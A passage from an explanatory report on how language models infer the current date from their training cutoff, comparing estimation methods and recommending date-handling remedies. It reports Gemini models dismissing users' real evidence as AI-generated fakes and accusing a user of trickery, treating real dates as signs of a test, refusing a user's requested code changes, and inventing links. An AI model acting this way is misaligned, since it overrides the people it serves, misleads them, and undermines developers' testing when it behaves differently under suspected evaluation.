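| OLMo 2 | 2 | 6 | 31 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 49 |

The two methods are about equally accurate for models trained on the Pile, but verb tense is more accurate for models trained on any of the other datasets. Weighting the six training sets equally raises the average error to 1.15 years for tense and 3.3 years for perplexity, so the ranking doesn't depend on having several similar models in the sample. It also doesn't depend on the disputed end date of the Pile. If March 2020 were the right date for the five Pile models, perplexity's average error over all 13 models would fall only to about 2.5 years.

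The finer version would have done better still without OLMo 2 7B, which switched tense at January 2029, more than five years after its training data ends. The other twelve models were off by less than five months on average. An error this large is a reason to check the month against the year from the plain version, which was 2024 for OLMo 2 7B and would have revealed the problem.

An estimate in whole years is also less exact than an average of 0.85 suggests. The researchers count 2024 as twelve months wrong for OLMo 2 7B, although its data end in December 2023. They count 2023 as exactly right for OLMo 2 1B. For data that end in December, that year or the next would be a reasonable answer.

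Verb tense is therefore better for finding the end of the training data. Cheng and colleagues designed the perplexity test to measure the effective cutoff, so this doesn't count against it. In OLMo 2, for example, the short pretraining stage moved the associative year to 2023 or 2024, but the resulting base models still match the Wikipedia of 2018 best. Both results can be correct. The 2018 match is more useful for judging whether the model's encyclopedia knowledge is up to date, and verb tense is the better way to estimate when Ai2 stopped collecting text.

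Measuring verb tense also takes far less computation. A test of the years 1950 to 2050 needs 101 short prompts and one set of next-word probabilities for each. The five verbs usually receive most of the probability, so an API that returns only the most likely tokens might be enough. But the accuracy figures apply to base models and one sentence frame, and commercial APIs mostly offer post-trained models, sometimes with a hidden date. The method is therefore most useful for an open base model whose developer hasn't published a cutoff.

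The direction of the errors also matters when backtesting forecasts, because an underestimate sets the boundary too early. For RedPajama and Falcon RW, the estimate was 2021, but the data ran into 2023.

### Whether the assumed year affects factual answers

Van Adrichem and colleagues' edits changed which verb follows a year, but they report no test of whether the edited models also named different champions or presidents. Their results therefore don't show that a model with an associative year of 2022 answers undated questions as of 2022. One could test this fairly simply by editing OLMo 2 1B to an associative year of 2017, asking it undated questions about office-holders, and seeing whether its answers also shift to earlier office-holders.

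A year written in the question affects the answer. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", which should end with Real Madrid. If the year is changed to 2020, the sentence should end with Juventus. They used four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept only facts for which a model was right about at least two years with different correct answers.

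The researchers blocked the flow of information between words and found that the year influences the answer in two ways. It changes how the model represents the person's name, and it acts directly on the last word before the answer. The two effects are roughly additive, and both occur in most questions. When they copied the representation of the name from the 2010 sentence into the 2020 one, the answer for 2010 became more likely and the answer for 2020 less likely, with little effect on answers for other years.

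When a question is undated, the model may use its assumed year in the same way, or it may just give the answer that was most common in its training text. Niwa and colleagues describe the assumed year as a separate subject from their own, so their experiments don't settle which it does.

The available evidence suggests that the year a model names is at best loosely linked to how current its answers are. After SFT, OLMo 2 consistently named 2023 as the current year. But when van Adrichem and colleagues asked the two post-trained OLMo 2 models about the same 18 recurring facts as the base models, only 25% of the responses were current for 2023. The models declined to answer 54% of the time, invented an answer 5% of the time, and gave an outdated one in the remaining 16%.

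The assumed period can also change with the subject of the question. The LessWrong forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* describes giving GPT-4.1 questions that mention a month but no year and asking for answers of a word or a name. The model answered "Yes" to the question in the title and to whether any mammoths were still alive in December, and it named Adolf Hitler as the ruler of Germany on December 7. The writer admits picking the German example partly for effect, and a one-word answer leaves no room to ask which December the question means. Still, no single assumed year could produce all of these answers, since the last mammoths died thousands of years before Obama took office.

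## When the assumed date meets the real one

Conversations often contain a date later than the one the model assumes, perhaps in a log file, a news article or the user's message. The model can accept the later date and reason from it, or keep its assumed date and look for something wrong with the evidence. Google's Gemini models have often kept the assumed date.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had early access and tried the model the day before. According to a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana (2025), Gemini 3 would not accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trying to trick it. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it answered that they were AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images.

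He then realized that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 confirmed the date and the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It apologized and wrote that its "internal clock was wrong", although language models have no internal clock.

The report attributes this to pretraining data that ended in 2024, which fits Gemini 3 Pro's steep drop on LLMLagBench at the end of that year. Missing data explains why the model didn't recognize the news, but not why it called the news fake. Someone who returns from ten months at an Antarctic station doesn't know the headlines either, but expects there to be some. Gemini 3 treated the end of its data as the present, so anything later looked like an error or a trick.

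It is less clear why search worked when the screenshots didn't. A user can forge a screenshot more easily than the results of a search the model runs itself, so some extra trust in the search is reasonable. Turning on the tool may also have added instructions or a date to the prompt, so the results may not have been the only change. Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt.

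The forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025) describes an earlier case. A user was working on a script with Gemini 2.5 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, when the model wrote that the dates in the script's output were far in the future and attributed them to the computer's clock. The user replied that it was April 3, 2025. The model's reasoning listed a typo, a sincere mistake, a test and a wrong clock as possible explanations, but not that the user was right. The model then answered that the date was April 3, 2024.

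Errors like this can waste a lot of work. Another user in that discussion had asked for help with a Windows network, and the model kept attributing the problem to a wrong system date, so the user looked for a fault that didn't exist. The January 2026 forum post *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* (raoul, 2026) reports that the model treated a 2026 date in a log as a bug, tried to fix it and would not make the changes raoul had asked for. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026) describes how the model in Google's coding tool offered to add references to a website and made up the links. The same user got working links from the ordinary Gemini app.

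### The real date as a sign of a test

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some apps show users this text or a summary of it. In several accounts, Gemini 3's reasoning treated the real date as fiction or as part of a test. One user asked the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the reasoning placed the real world in 2023 or 2024 and treated the newsletter as a story set in an imagined future. The suggested edits showed no sign of this.

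In February 2026, another user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The answer was reasonable, but in its reasoning the model treated news from 2026 as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". For a question about the vice president, it inferred that someone was testing how it handled future information, and it treated the date in the prompt as further evidence of this. In May 2026, GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, made a similar mistake when it cited the correct date from its prompt in its reasoning but described it as a date in the future.

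Google's developer documentation doesn't explain the behaviour, but it offers a workaround. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends instructing Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model in the family, to follow the date it has been given when it writes search queries, and adding "Remember it is 2026 this year." The instruction refers to a date the developer has already supplied, so Google apparently found that supplying it isn't always enough. The page doesn't mention models suspecting a test.

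These accounts show that models sometimes cite a late date as a reason to suspect a test, but they don't show that the date causes the suspicion. During an ordinary coding task that needed no search, the newsletter's writer asked Gemini 3 how likely it was that someone was evaluating it. The answers ranged from 10 to 65%. The writer suspects that Google trained the model on so many evaluations that it came to expect them. If so, the date may only add to a suspicion the model was already likely to have. Users tend to post the strangest examples, and nobody has counted how often models react this way. A fairer test would give a model the same tasks with dates 1, 12 and 24 months after its cutoff and count how often its reasoning mentions a test.

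A date after the cutoff is poor evidence that a model is being tested, because every conversation with a released model takes place after its training data end. Developers run many of their own tests before release, when the gap is smaller. Backtests of forecasting often use an even earlier date, sometimes one before the cutoff. A date a year past the cutoff is therefore, if anything, slight evidence of real use.

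A model that mistakes real users for testers may behave differently with them, and not necessarily better. This matters for safety because developers test models to find out how they will behave with real users. In some behavioural tests, Gemini took undesired actions even while describing the setting as contrived in its reasoning, typically because it treated the setting as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

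### "2027 is not next year"

In January 2026, several chatbots made a different mistake. They gave the current year correctly but answered that 2027 was not next year. Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, asked Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, whether 2027 was next year. The reply was that 2027 was two years away from the current year, 2026, and that next year was 2028. In another instance, the summary gave the current year as 2025. GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began with "No", then corrected themselves in the same answer. Claude had also given the full date, January 15, 2026.

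This may happen partly because a model that answers directly writes "No" before it has written down the current year and added one. Until then it relies on associations from training, and in text from 2025 or earlier, 2027 was at least two years away. The claim in Google's summary would have been right a year earlier. ChatGPT and Claude answered correctly once they had written out the date.

This resembles the gap that van Adrichem and colleagues found between the year a model names and the year at which its verbs change tense. But they didn't test the phrase "next year" or any of the chatbots involved, so the connection is conjecture. One could test it by setting the date to various years and asking each time whether the following year is next year. If old associations are responsible, the model should make the mistake mainly for years after its training data ends.

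Landymore adds that Gemini 3 answered correctly. However, according to the article, the model was asked what next year is, which is easier than a yes-or-no question because it can't start with a wrong "No".

Both mistakes concern today's date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) measured a different failure in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*: models lose track of the time between messages. Even with timestamps, no model reached 65% agreement with people on when to look something up again, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

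### Estimating the date without a clock

A model with no date in its prompt can still make a good estimate. It needs its cutoff, the usual gap between a cutoff and a release, and the usual length of time people use a model. Suppose the gap is *g* months and people use the model evenly for *u* months after release. Then:

average time since the cutoff = g + u/2

If a model is released 5 months after its cutoff and used for 12 months, the real date during use is between 5 and 17 months past the cutoff, and 11 months past it on average. Many models treat the end of their training data as the present, so they assume a date when the public could not yet have used them.

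Tern, the invented model, has training data that end in March 2025. On these assumptions, people use it from September 2025 to August 2026. Four of those months are in 2025 and eight are in 2026, so Tern should answer 2026, with a two in three chance of being right. Its best estimate of the month is February 2026. In the first section, people were still using Tern in October 2026, which is later than assumed here. The estimate is eight months off in that case, compared with 21 months for Tern's assumed date of January 2025.

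If Tern had only a rough estimate of its knowledge cutoff, it would have to make two corrections to estimate the current date. It would first add months to the cutoff to correct for thin coverage of recent events, then another 11 months to account for the time before release and in use.

The gap varies between real models. The table uses published dates for four of them and assumes their use is spread evenly over either one or two years.

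| Model | Months from cutoff to release | Average over one year of use | Average over two years of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| The example above | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 | 16 | 22 |

The trend towards shorter gaps that Paleka and colleagues noticed lowers the estimate. The estimate also falls if new models come out often and users switch to each one right away. If use of a model halves every three months, the average use comes 4.3 months after release instead of six, and the average date of use in the first example is about nine months past the cutoff.

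Old models that stay in service raise the estimate. In 2026, Willison described ChatGPT's voice mode as a model from the GPT-4o era and noted that it gave its cutoff as April 2024, at least 20 months earlier. That date is self-reported, so it may be wrong. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which tests models on puzzles written by people, used both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5.5. Haiku 4.5's training data had ended 14 months before Opus 5.5 came out in late September 2026, while Opus 5.5 had a stated cutoff of June 2026.

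The estimated year can still be wrong. Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026 and came out that July. Of the 12 months after its release, five are in 2026 and seven in 2027, so 2027 is slightly more likely by this estimate, but wrong for anyone using the model in October 2026. A model should therefore give its best guess with a short warning, such as "probably 2027, possibly 2026, but I can't check", and drop the guess as soon as it gets better information. Saying only that it can't know the date would be less useful, especially to someone who has asked for a guess.

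Developers could teach this in post-training, but example conversations that always contain the same year would make the model too sure of it.

### When to believe a date from the user

The same estimate shows why Gemini should have believed its users. Suppose 99 of 100 people who mention today's date give the right month, and the wrong answers are spread evenly over ten years. Before reading the message, a model with the 12-month window above gives each month in the window a probability of 1/12. If the user then names one of those months, the two explanations compare as follows:

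the user is right: 0.99 × 1/12 ≈ 0.083

the user is wrong: 0.01 × 1/120 ≈ 0.00008

The date is about a thousand times as likely to be right as wrong. Even if one user in ten gave a wrong date, it would still be 90 times as likely to be right. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. It changes only if the model assigns almost no probability to a date after its training data, as Gemini 2.5 did when its reasoning rated a typo the most likely explanation.

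A model should accept any date from its cutoff to several years afterwards unless something else contradicts it. A date decades ahead is more likely to be a mistake or part of a game, though the model can use it in the answer and say that it may be wrong. A date before the cutoff can't be the real one if the model has information about later events. The user may still have a good reason for giving it, such as a backtest or a historical story, so the model can use the date without treating it as real.

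A date from software usually deserves more trust than one from a user, but software can be wrong. In *Date provided in user_info shows 2025 (in 2026)* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reports that the editor gave the year as 2025 in February 2026. If a user corrects a date from software and recent files or news support the correction, the model should accept it. For a legal deadline or a scheduled payment, the model should check the date with a tool or ask.

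### A date in the system prompt

The simplest remedy is to have the software put today's date in the system prompt. This takes only a few tokens and usually lets the model give the right date, but in the test of Vietnamese provinces, most models still didn't use the new map.

Some of the newest models respond better. Phan and Nguyen compared 16 models with and without a date in the system prompt. Without a date, 12 of them gave only the old province for 89 to 100% of the provinces that had been absorbed into others. For Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer, the figure was 6 to 70%, and a date after the reform lowered it to between 0 and 38%. A date before the reform raised it to at least 80%, so for these four models an outdated date could be worse than no date.

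Phan and Nguyen suggest that the model may treat a date in the system prompt as the present date, but a date in the question as a limit on what the question is about. This would explain why adding "as of August 2025" to a question can lead the model to give a newer fact when the same date in the system prompt doesn't. A user who needs the current rule can therefore repeat the date in the question.

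Adding a date can have side effects, such as the small changes in test scores that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) searched for more harmful dates and found some that made small Llama models refuse ordinary test questions. One refusal included the claim that the model's knowledge had stopped in 1963. For Llama 3.2 3B, most of the drop in scores disappeared when the researchers changed the cutoff stated in the prompt to 1900, so a current date that falls before the stated cutoff seems to be part of the problem. The drop nearly vanished with plausible dates, so an operator who supplies the real date should see little of this effect.

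Software should fill in the current date automatically. An earlier version of the line Google recommends for Gemini 3 Flash ended with 2025 instead of 2026, so any application that still uses that version gives the model the wrong year.

### Searching before answering

A model has to get missing facts from a search or a document, and Google advises developers to turn on search whenever a model may need obscure or recent facts. *AX is the New AEO* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use company websites, cites a finding that leading models search for about nine in ten questions that depend on recent information. The main problem with the remaining tenth is that the user may not notice that the model didn't search.

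Search also fails if the model doesn't accept the results. In the February 2026 accounts, Gemini 3 Pro found current news and spent part of its reasoning on whether the news was real. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the main drawback was the extra time. In the forum discussion *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, a user seeking current results from Gemini 2.5 Flash reports that it described the 2025 Super Bowl as yet to happen. A reply suggests putting the date and time in the system instructions. Search and a date in the instructions work best together, because a model that has the date can tell which results are recent.

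An agent with search can still have outdated information if its searches return mostly old pages. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (2025) gave an AI agent search tools that covered different periods and had it complete scientific abstracts. The agent's performance depended on the period covered, but using a different base model or telling the agent to reason step by step reduced the effect.

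### Searches with the wrong year

A model can reinforce its own wrong date by adding the assumed year to a search query. A query that ends in "2024" favours pages from 2024, which then seem to confirm that 2024 is the present. Cursor users have documented several cases in *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025), *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* (2025) and *Cursor not aware about the date when thinking* (2026).

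| Date | Model | Search query |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | supabase cli macos homebrew 2024 |
| 2025 | Not stated | Cursor IDE best practices 2024 |
| March 2026 | Composer 1.5 | opentelemetry-python metrics exporter OTLP FastAPI worker 2024 |

None of these users had asked about 2024. The March 2026 query was two years out of date, and a reply in that discussion called the problem a known issue that had been fixed before. The wrong year seems to change with the training data, since another user recalled that the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 added "2023" to page footers. In the 2025 discussions, users found that stating the date in the conversation helped.

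*Fix Claude Code adding 2024 to web searches* (2025) describes the same fault in Anthropic's coding tool and recommends a small add-on that corrects the year before each search. An add-on like this has to leave the year unchanged in some queries, such as those about the 2024 US election.

Instructions about which year to use in a search can backfire. Hugging Face's open-source chat program told models to use the actual year for past events, "not today's year". According to *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters* (2026), a note on a change to the program's code, models treated this as a ban on the current year in any search and filled in start and end dates with old dates from training. The new instructions tell models to use the historical year for past events and today's year for current topics, and to end date ranges today unless the user asks for something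 else. They also give today's date in the format that search tools expect, such as 2026-02-25, so the model can copy it. The note doesn't include any measurement of how well this worked.

Newer versions of ChatGPT add the current year to their web searches much more often. *AX is the New AEO* cites data from Kaya on three generations of ChatGPT between January and May 2026. Among runs on the Business plan that included a web search, the share with searches tied to the current year rose from 6% to 87%. Many of the other January runs may have used no year rather than a wrong one.

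Adding the right year to a search query doesn't always help either. The official page for a tax threshold or a software library may be current without mentioning the year, so a search engine given "2026" could rank it below a newer but less reliable article. Leaving out the year and filtering by date avoids this, but as Paleka and colleagues found with the Nobel Peace Prize, the date on a search result can be wrong.
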